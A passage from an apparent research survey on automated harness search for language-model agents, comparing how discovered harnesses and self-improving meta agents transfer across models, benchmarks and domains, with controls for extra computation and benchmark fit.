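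By the rule of thumb used earlier, the margins of error at 64 attempts are about 8 points for FiNER and GoEmotions and about 6 for Banking77. Only the Banking77 loss is clearly larger than chance could explain, so for someone who needs a single answer to each question, the harness did no measurable harm on FiNER or GoEmotions.

### The same search method on nine new datasets

Kim and colleagues used a search method that Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Meta-Harness*. In this method, the optimizer model works as a coding agent with access to the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate. Lee's team ran a search on the same three original datasets, but with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and reached a much more positive conclusion about transfer.

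The harness from Lee and colleagues' search builds one prompt for each question, which lists the possible labels, gives the most relevant example of each, and then shows pairs of similar examples that have different labels. Lee and colleagues tested this harness on nine new datasets, including the three that Kim and colleagues later used, and compared it with simpler prompts containing labelled examples and with ACE, a hand-made harness that writes lessons from the examples into a growing set of notes. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with one attempt.

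| Dataset | 32 examples | All examples | ACE | Discovered harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 62.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 67.0 |
| GoEmotions | 43.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Banking77 | 86.0 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| SciCite (why a paper cites another) | 38.7 | 35.3 | 40.7 | 53.3 |
| Average of all nine | 69.6 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 73.1 |

On average, the discovered harness beat the best hand-made one, ACE, by 2.9 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2.3. Without SciCite, the lead falls to 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

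The share of the gain retained on new datasets depends heavily on the baseline. The harness beat the prompt containing all the examples by 7.8 points on the original datasets and 4.9 on the new ones, retaining 63% of its gain. It beat the prompt containing 32 examples by 13.2 points on the original datasets and 3.5 on the new ones, retaining 27%.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the harness captured strategies that work for text classification generally. Their conclusion seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two teams' single-attempt results are similar on the three datasets they share. Both harnesses gained a little on FiNER and GoEmotions, and neither beat the better simple prompt on Banking77. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Kim and colleagues emphasise results from 64 attempts, which Lee and colleagues did not test, while the average in *Meta-Harness*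 includes six other datasets, one with a very large gain.

The harnesses also differ. Lee and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the optimizer model, and their search selected a harness that builds the same kind of prompt for every dataset. Kim and colleagues used Opus 5 and a smaller search model, and their search selected a harness that switches between prompts. Each team tested only one harness on new datasets, so we can learn little from either result about how often the method finds a design that transfers.

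Lee and colleagues argue that overfitting is easier to spot in code than in a model's weights, because hard-coded answers and brittle rules are visible. That is true, but the rule that failed on Banking77 contains no dataset names or answers. To spot the problem, a reviewer would have to know that some datasets with many labels allow only one answer, and notice that the prompt allows more than one.

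All of these tests involve labelling text, so the kind of task changes only slightly, if at all. Another *Meta-Harness* experiment, on Terminal-Bench, used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final evaluation, so it does not test new tasks. Its main discovery was to give the model a list of the installed languages and tools before it starts work. This would probably help with other command-line tasks, but it has no use in text classification.

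### A mathematics harness with other models

In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues searched for a harness that helps a model solve olympiad problems by showing it similar problems with solutions. The harness they found picks these from a collection of more than 500,000. It uses keywords to classify the new problem as combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, then applies different search rules to each type. For geometry, for example, it retrieves one hard reference problem and the two closest matches.

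They chose the final harness by its scores with GPT-OSS-20B, then tested it on 200 new problems with that model and four others. The paper calls all five models held-out, but this report counts GPT-OSS-20B as the search model. With the harness, GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.0 points higher than it did without retrieved problems. The four new models gained about 5.1 points on average, ranging from 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4-nano.

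This result supports transfer between models, and the harness's contents make it plausible. The harness's rules depend on the subject of the problem rather than on a particular model's mistakes, and a worked solution might help any model.

However, most of the benefit comes from having the solutions. Ordinary keyword search without the special rules gained 3.4 points on average, compared with 4.7 for the discovered harness. A search by meaning that retrieved five problems gained 4.0, and it beat the discovered harness by 2.2 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The discovered rules added about one point over simple retrieval, which could well be noise.

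### Building a new harness for each domain

Another approach is to expect little transfer and search again in every domain. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for software engineering, data analysis, mathematics and digital assistance. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the harnesses and GPT-5 mini ran them. The main experiments test each harness on new tasks from the domain it was designed for, so the high scores are not evidence of transfer between domains.

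The optimizer model reads the logs of individual tasks and proposes changes, then merges the proposals and keeps those that seem useful across the domain. Skipping the merge lowered scores by 1.8 to 3.1 points on software and data tasks. One rule for data analysis is to test predictions on data not used for training, which could help wherever an agent trains a predictive model. A rule for software engineering is to check that a patch isn't empty before submitting it, which is useless for a maths problem.

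These harnesses scored an average of 66.2% over 13 benchmarks, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative method. Hao and colleagues used only about 20 tasks per domain for the search, and each search cost between $7 and $27. At that price, running a new search is again a realistic alternative to reusing an existing harness.

### Transferring the ability to improve

If a harness has to change for each domain, the procedure that changes it could still be reusable. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Their improver is a program that takes a solution s, a way of scoring it u and a language model L, and returns a better solution:

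s′ = I(u, s, L)

The seed improver prompts the model for several improved versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Its score is then the average quality of the solutions it produces for a set of tasks:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-4 to improve the improver on one problem, learning parity with noise. A hidden rule labels strings of ones and zeros by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. The program has to predict the labels of new strings. They then took an improver that had done well after four rounds and ran it on five other problems without further changes. The scores are percentages.

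| New problem | Initial solution | After seed improver | After improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Maxcut (dividing a network) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improved version did better on all five problems. While the improver was rewriting itself, GPT-4 saw only placeholders for the task and solution, so it could not add hints about parity. The strategies it invented were general search methods, such as keeping the best few solutions and developing each further.

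Still, the evidence comes from one improver, chosen because it was among the better ones, and all five new problems are short programming puzzles with automatic scoring. Some of the gain may come from using more model calls. On the original problem, a simple hand-written improver that repeated its search until the budget ran out scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the seed. The transfer test did not include this hand-written improver. The method also needed a strong model. With GPT-3.5, only 12% of runs improved the improver by at least 3%.

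### From reviewing papers to grading proofs

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger change of domain. It extended the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a fixed, hand-written prompt determines how the search proposes improvements. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which carries out the task, with a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, so the search can change how it proposes improvements.

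The searches covered two domains at once. In one, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the searches, the robot had to learn to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The best agents scored 0.372 on this new task, compared with 0.060 for the starting agent and 0.348 for a reward based directly on height.

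The task agents could therefore handle a new goal in the same simulator, partly because they had accumulated notes on which variables the simulator provides. These notes are as useful for jumping as for walking. The starting agent often used variables that didn't exist, so its reward functions failed to run.

They are useless for the next test, grading solutions to olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of five earlier searches. They chose the ones whose descendants had improved fastest, using only scores from the earlier domains. All five task agents scored 0 on grading. Each meta agent then had 50 attempts to write a better task agent, and could not change itself during the test. The measure, called imp@50, is

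imp@50 = test score of the best agent produced − test score of the starting agent

where validation tasks decide which agent is best. To find out which part of the hyperagent mattered, they also transferred each part alone.

| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five searches | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
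| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The worst result with a transferred meta agent was 0.54, far above the best result with neither part, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. As another control, Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted by hand for paper review and robotics. Those agents produced a median gain of zero, though a fixed prompt still determined what they should change. The successful meta agents had added a record of scores over time and a memory of which changes had worked. Both are useful for improving any kind of agent.

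The gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting task agent scores 0 on grading because its answers are in the wrong format, so part of the 0.63 comes from fixing the format, as with the broken GAIA seed in *HarnessOpt-Bench*. ProofAutoGrader, a hand-made harness for the same job, scores 0.67 without any search. The original meta agent is also a weak baseline, because its entire prompt is an instruction to modify any part of the code, with no advice to study the failures first. A transferred meta agent might have a much smaller advantage over one with a sensible hand-written prompt.

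The advantage also shrank with a longer search. When both versions could keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds, the best agents scored 0.64 with transfer and 0.61 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer therefore gave the search a much better start but did not clearly improve the final result.

In another run, a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader and raised ProofAutoGrader's score on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This suggests that the meta agent can improve a good harness as well as repair a broken one. But the full benchmark includes tasks used in the search, and the original meta agent was not given a matching run.

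### Why a good improver need not produce a transferable agent

The hyperagents show that the ability to improve agents can transfer to a new kind of task even when the agents themselves do not. All five task agents failed completely at grading, but all five meta agents soon produced agents that could do it. The meta agents had access to results on 100 training tasks, and the search used another 100 to choose among the new agents. This amounts to using a better search method to build a new harness. It gives no reason to expect the resulting grader to work in a third domain, and a good meta agent might even fit each harness more closely to its own tasks.

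The fact that a harness transfers is equally weak evidence that an improver will. A harness that makes five attempts and returns the most common answer may help with many kinds of question, but it contains no method for finding out why an agent fails. The search that found it may also have succeeded only because someone wrote good prompts for the domain where the search was run.

Coding is a partial exception, because rewriting a harness is a programming task. A better file editor helps the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent both fix bugs and rewrite itself, whereas getting better at judging conference papers does not help an agent program.

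Someone with no graded tasks in the new domain can still benefit from a transferable harness, but not from an improver, which needs those tasks to work.

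## What does transfer show about what the search learned?

If a harness raises scores in a new setting, something in it is useful there, but a transfer test does not show what. The search may have removed an obstacle in its starting program, or it may only have added more attempts at each task. Either change can help a new model on new tasks, so distinguishing between them requires other comparisons.

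### Four explanations of a gain

A search can make a general repair by fixing a defect in the seed harness that would hamper almost any model. The most likely example is the improvement to the crude file editor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed. A search can also compensate for a weakness of the search model, as when a harness interrupts Gemma-4-31B's loops of repeated commands. It can fit the harness to a benchmark's format or grading, as with the rule against editing test files that Yang and colleagues found very valuable. Or it can add computation, as with the growing number of parallel attempts in the OfficeQA search.

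These explanations predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | New model, same benchmark | Same model, similar benchmark | Same model, different format or grading | Seed harness given equal computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General repair | gain | gain | gain, if the tasks need the repaired part | gain remains |
| Model compensation | gain only if the new model shares the weakness | gain | gain, if the weakness matters there | gain remains |
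| Benchmark fit | gain | gain | no gain, or a loss | gain remains |
| Extra attempts | gain | gain | gain, if the harness can recognise a good attempt | gain disappears |

The table shows that changing only the model mainly tests for model compensation. A harness fitted to a benchmark's grading still scores well with a new model, because the grading stays the same. It also scores well on a similar benchmark, just as the rule about test files helped in many languages. Real results are rarely this clear-cut, because most harnesses contain several kinds of change.

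General repairs and extra attempts are even harder to tell apart, since both should transfer widely. Suppose a harness makes three independent attempts at each task and keeps any that passes a reliable check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the harness succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. If the model used in the search has p = 0.3 on every task, its success rate rises from 30% to 65.7%. If a new model has p = 0.5, its success rate rises from 50% to 87.5%. The gains are 35.7 and 37.5 points, so the retained share is 105%, even though the search learned nothing about the tasks or either model.

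### Would simple retries do as well?

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared a harness search with plain retries on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method was allowed five attempts per task and started from the same harness, which had only a shell. The search used an existing method, Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that looks up other people's harnesses.

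In one setting, the agents could not see the results of the benchmark's tests, so the model had to judge its own work. In the other, they could see the results and use them to pick a successful attempt. The table gives average success rates in percent for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, at least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
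| Seed harness, single attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness adapted to each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

The shared harness did worse than independent attempts in both settings. In the setting with test results, most of the gap came from GPT-5.4 mini, which solved 64.6% of the tasks with the shared harness and 74.1% with independent attempts. For the two stronger models, both methods averaged about 86%. The search therefore added nothing beyond what retries would have achieved. A single attempt succeeded 69.7% of the time with the evolved harness, only 2.1 points more than with the seed.

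This comparison is slightly unfair to harness search because it counts the whole cost of the search against the 89 tasks. A company could reuse a good harness on thousands of later tasks, but it would have to pay for retries on each one. However, when Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks and tested on 34 new tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the search. With so few test tasks, the margin of error for each model is roughly 13 to 16 points, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

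They suggest that scores on Terminal-Bench may not depend much on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve. They therefore repeated the comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. The score reflects how many levels the agent completes and how efficiently it completes them compared with people. They started from VISTA, a strong harness for these games, with its memory switched off.

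With the same budget of 2,000 game actions, agents that could rewrite their harness while playing scored far higher than agents that could only revise their play. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 instead of 43.3, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 instead of 21.1. Memory alone raised the scores to 59.3 and 25.9. The rest of the gain came from skills and tools that the agents wrote, such as a tool that compares successive frames of a game.

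Extra attempts cannot easily explain gains this large, because both groups had the same number of actions, though not necessarily the same number of tokens. On a second set of long games, the advantage over repeated revision was smaller, at 13.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. In both experiments, each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing. Nobody tested the adapted harnesses on other games, so a harness could do much more than retry and still have no features that transfer.

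### More reliable, or able to solve more?

Another way to test a gain is to give both the seed harness and the optimised one dozens of attempts at each task. The advantage should mostly disappear if the optimised harness only makes several attempts internally and merges them, but it should last if that harness makes previously impossible tasks possible. Kim and colleagues ran this test on the benchmarks they had used to optimise their harnesses.

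On LawBench, the seed harness solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The discovered harness solved 56, keeping 49 of the original 53, losing 4 and adding 7. The table shows how each group contributed to the 25.14-point gain at one attempt.

| Tasks | Number | Contribution to the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once with both harnesses | 49 | +21.02 |
| Solved only with the discovered harness | 7 | +4.64 |
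| Solved only with the seed harness | 4 | −0.52 |

About 84% of the gain therefore came from tasks that GPT-OSS-20B could already solve some of the time. Its success rate on those 49 tasks rose by 43 points on average. It also solved the seven new tasks too consistently for luck alone to explain. To contribute 4.64 points, it must have solved them in about two-thirds of its attempts, after failing all 64 attempts with the seed harness.

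The comparison with the larger GPT-OSS-120B depends on the number of attempts. On the first attempt, the larger model with the seed harness solved 28.0% of LawBench tasks, while the smaller model with the discovered harness solved 44.0%. After 64 attempts, the larger model led by 60% to 56%. The discovered harness had made the smaller model more dependable on familiar tasks, but the larger model could still solve a few more of them given enough attempts.

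Kim and colleagues found a similar limit on the hardest HotpotQA questions. With 128 attempts at each of 41 questions, Qwen3-8B answered 29 (70.73%) at least once using the seed harness and 29 or 30 (73.17%) using each of two discovered harnesses. Qwen3-32B answered 32 (78.05%) using the seed harness, only two or three more. A further search focused on hard questions raised single-attempt success from 56.88% to 59.28%, but the number answered at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 30.

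On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps, the range of solvable tasks did grow. The number of hard tasks that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 52 to between 56 and 58, out of what appear to be 63. The same model also reached 58 with the seed harness when it used more reasoning.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a harness has more scope when an agent interacts with its surroundings, because better actions bring in new information. One HotpotQA question depended on a page about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The seed harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the page in 128 attempts. The discovered harness searched for the newly identified name, found the page in 125 of 128 attempts, and answered correctly in 122.

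This looks like a general fix. The seed came from the same HotpotQA program that Agrawal and colleagues had optimised with GEPA. Their search found a similar fix, and the resulting prompts also helped a new model, GPT-4.1 Mini.

Extra attempts are an unlikely explanation, because Kim and colleagues limited both harnesses to four model calls and two searches per question. When they raised both limits to twelve in a separate set of design searches, average single-attempt success was 0.9 points higher, well within the variation between design searches.

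Kim and colleagues also reduced the effect of answer format. HotpotQA's usual scorer requires an exact match, so it rejects "Marcy Playground was formed first" when the reference answer is "Marcy Playground". Under this rule, Qwen3-32B scored below the smaller Qwen3-8B. Kim and colleagues accepted any response that contained the reference answer and that a language model judged correct, and the larger model then scored higher. Under the original rule, a harness that only shortened the larger model's answers could have shown a large gain.

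### Gains on tool use but not on reasoning

If searches mostly made general improvements, we might expect them to help on many kinds of task. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), which predates *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared seven combinations of coding agent, tools and optimizer model. It ran three searches with each combination on each of five benchmarks, for a total of 105, with GPT-4.1 mini as the search model.

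The average gain was about 8 points on each of three benchmarks that involve tools: GAIA, SimpleQA (factual questions), and TAU-Bench Retail (requests from a shop's customers). It was about 2 points on GPQA (science questions) and less than 1 point on MATH (competition problems).

More searching did not help on GPQA or MATH. Ursekar and colleagues varied the number of evaluations per search from 2 to 32, and average test scores stayed between 60.0% and 63.0% on GPQA and between 89.0% and 89.7% on MATH. They conclude that the model's ability limits the scores. That is plausible for GPQA, but on MATH the seed harness already scored 87%, so there was little to gain.

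The seeds also differed in how much there was to repair. The GAIA seed had no tools and scored 7%, so giving it a way to look things up was an obvious improvement. A prompt for a self-contained science question has no gap that obvious. The contrast between tool use and reasoning may therefore reflect what these seeds lacked as much as a general rule about what a harness can improve. The contrast does suggest that extra attempts were not the main source of the gains, since a harness can also take a vote among several answers to a science question. But the searches may not have tried voting often, because more than half of their later rounds included changes to prompts.

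Ursekar and colleagues then ran some of the best harnesses with other models. The clearest success was on TAU-Bench Retail, where the best search with one of the combinations had raised GPT-4.1 mini from about 38% to 72%. The same harness raised GPT-4.1 by 24 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 22. The search had evidently fixed something that also hampered much stronger models, which makes model compensation less likely to be the main cause. Because the benchmark stayed the same, these results don't show how much the search had tailored the harness to the shop's particular rules.

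On GAIA, one harness gained 5 to 8 points with GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models but lost 6 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a blog post on *VeRO*, the researchers report that new tools and workflow changes tended to transfer better than changes made mostly to prompts. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is at best a hint.

### Which changes produced the gain?

A discovered harness is readable, but reading it doesn't establish why it works. *DarwinX* (2026) reports a harness that raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 75.5% to 83.2%. The search had added seven skills, and they seem useful to any agent because they all concern checking the work and none contain knowledge of a particular field. But the search selected the skills together, and the paper describes its analysis of them as exploratory because nobody tested them one at a time.

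*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* describes an experiment that added single edits from the discovered harnesses to the original navigation agents. For MapGPT, two different search methods had each found an edit that improved how the agent describes its surroundings. One of these edits alone gained 5.7 points, compared with 5.6 for the complete harness it came from. The other gained 5.2 points, compared with 6.6 for its complete harness. The remaining edits ranged from a small gain to a loss of 3.6 points, and the search methods had not identified which edits mattered.

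The same experiment shows that extra computation can make an agent worse. The search added a vote among three samples to SmartWay, the agent that got much worse afterward. Adding only this vote lowered the success rate by 7.0 points.

Testing edits one at a time can also mislead, because some work only in combination. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a harness for a 9B model included a ledger and a file of lessons. The ledger alone made no measurable difference, but the two together raised the score on held-out tasks by 0.092, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing several checks meant to enforce good behaviour had no measurable effect on the development tasks. For a 4B model, removing one such check also made no difference on those tasks, but it lowered the held-out score by 0.077. A part that makes no measurable difference on the development tasks may therefore still matter on other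 tasks.

Even when a search fixes a real bug, the fix may not explain why the harness improved. In a case study in *VeRO*, Ursekar and colleagues ran three searches on Terminal-Bench 2, starting from an agent that solved 27 of the 89 tasks. Two of the searches fixed the same bug in the code that reads tool requests, which had caused 11 of the starting agent's 41 crashes. One of the resulting harnesses solved 30 tasks. The other still solved 27 because its other changes broke as many tasks as the fix rescued. The third search produced the best harness, which solved 33 tasks without the fix and improved by shortening the text sent to the model.

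In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked for patterns across many individual prompt revisions. Their main data were 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from the optimiser DSPy, covering five models and eleven benchmarks. They classified what each revision added and compared the accompanying change in accuracy with that of other revisions, adjusting for features of the earlier prompt such as its length.

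Only four associations remained after they corrected for the number of comparisons:

| Kind of revision | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reminders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | mathematics | −10.3 |
| Adds requests to be brief or simple | logic | −8.3 |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant information | step-by-step sequences | −6.0 |
| Adds prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | step-by-step sequences | +6.2 |

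These results suggest that the benefit of an edit depends on the task, so a prompt could fail on a new benchmark because one kind of instruction lowers performance there. The evidence is only correlational. An optimiser may add reminders mainly when a prompt is already doing badly, and most revisions change several things at once. The large figure for mathematics comes mostly from one dataset, MultiArith. On GSM8K, the unadjusted difference was only about 2 points.

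### Would another search learn the same thing?

Even a careful study of one harness may describe a single lucky or unlucky search. In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) repeated each search up to 16 times, using four different batches of tasks. GPT-5.4 mini ran the harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7 usually wrote the changes. The searches did not use the final test tasks.

One method, a simple hill climb, could edit the prompt and the code that handles tool requests, and it kept any change that raised the score. On a newer version of the retail benchmark, its best harness scored 23.0 points higher than the starting harness. On its least successful batch, the harnesses lost an average of 13.5 points. Only 58% of the searches produced any improvement on the test tasks, and the average gain was 3.2 points. Because the results varied this much, a single run of the search could be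 misleading.

Zhao and colleagues' own method, PRISM, was much more consistent. All of its searches improved the retail agent, by an average of 14.9 points. PRISM groups failures by cause and decides whether each group needs a change to the prompt, the handling of tool requests, or both. It also limits code changes to three patterns: correcting a malformed request, returning an error, and blocking an action until the agent has met its preconditions. Without these limits, the average gain fell to 4.7 points and a quarter of the searches produced no improvement.

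Repeatability also depends on the benchmark. On BFCL, which tests sequences of function calls, every method improved the agent in every search. The two searches in *AutoSaddler* also gave similar results. On the 112 GAIA2 tasks used to compare them, the second harness scored 2.1 points below the first and 7.1 points above the default agent. Two searches are too few to measure the variation, but the second makes it less likely that the first result was luck.

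### Does successful transfer show a general skill?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent also improved on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which makes it unlikely that the agent had memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues inferred that it had gained general skill rather than overfitted, but there are other possible explanations.

The new file editor and the repeated attempts could both help on Polyglot without the agent having become better at understanding programs or finding faults. A better editor removes an obstacle to using skills the model already has, while repeated attempts use more computation on the same skills, so the two support different conclusions about what the search learned.

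Both benchmarks also test the same kind of work, so the experiment would not reveal whether a habit, such as rejecting any solution that changes only test files, suits only that work. The transfer result is good evidence that the harness contains something reusable for this kind of coding task, but the experiment can't show that it is a general skill.

The word "skill" fits some discoveries better than others. Searching for a newly found name instead of repeating the question is a strategy that makes available an answer that repeated attempts did not reach. But Qwen3-8B could already write such a query when the harness prompted it to, so the design search found a way to use an existing ability.

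### Does failed transfer show overfitting?

It is also unsafe to infer overfitting from a failed transfer. Overfitting means that a harness suits the particular tasks used in the search and does worse on new tasks of the same kind, so the direct test is to use unseen tasks with the same model and benchmark. One search in *VeRO* raised the validation score on MATH from 78% to 92% without a matching improvement on the test problems, even with the same model. This is good evidence of either overfitting or a lucky validation score.

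A harness can pass that test and still fail to transfer. PRISM's rules for the retail agent check requests to particular tools. The rules helped on unseen retail tasks, so they reflect real knowledge of how to work with those tools. But Zhao and colleagues point out that they would do nothing in BFCL, which has none of those tools. Similarly, a harness that compensates for one model's habit may work on every new task that model attempts but be useless, or even harmful, to another model.

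Wang and colleagues interpret the lack of improvement on their 34 held-out tasks as a sign of severe overfitting and of shortcuts that work only on particular tasks. Their results fit a search that found little of value at least as well, because the evolved harness raised the single-attempt score by only 2.1 points even on the tasks used in the search.

### Controls that separate the explanations

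Four comparisons would make both inferences much safer. Each should use both the original model or benchmark and the new one, because part of the harness may help in only one of them.

The simplest control is to give the seed harness the same amount of computation as the discovered harness. If the discovered harness makes three attempts and uses a judge to choose among them, the seed should get three attempts and the same judge. Researchers should also match the total number of tokens, since one long attempt can use more than several short ones. Any remaining advantage must come from something other than extra computation.

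Researchers can find out what that is by removing one component at a time from the discovered harness and by adding each one alone to the seed. The ledger and lessons show why both tests matter. A component that helps every model is probably a general repair, while one that helps only the search model probably compensates for something specific to that model. Researchers can also check for benchmark fit by grading the same answers with a more lenient scorer, as Kim and colleagues did, or by moving to a benchmark that rewards different behaviour.

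Starting from a strong agent shows whether the search can improve on established practice. *VeRO*, by Ursekar and colleagues, compared searches that started from a minimal GAIA agent with searches that started from one with more tools, a longer prompt and support for more file types. The best harness from the minimal agent gained 11.5 points on GAIA, and the best from the stronger agent gained 6.9. On SimpleQA, the gains were 13.3 and 4.5 points, though with 45 questions the difference is only about four answers. The stronger agent's smaller gains suggest that some of the minimal agent's improvement came from adding features that good agents already have.

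The last control is a harness built for the new setting, which is particularly useful for interpreting a failed transfer. If that harness gains 20 points and the transferred one gains nothing, the original search learned something too specific to its own setting. If neither gains anything, the new setting may offer little for a harness to improve. That may be why the maths agents of Hu and colleagues did not help with GPQA, where even searches run on GPQA itself gained little or nothing.
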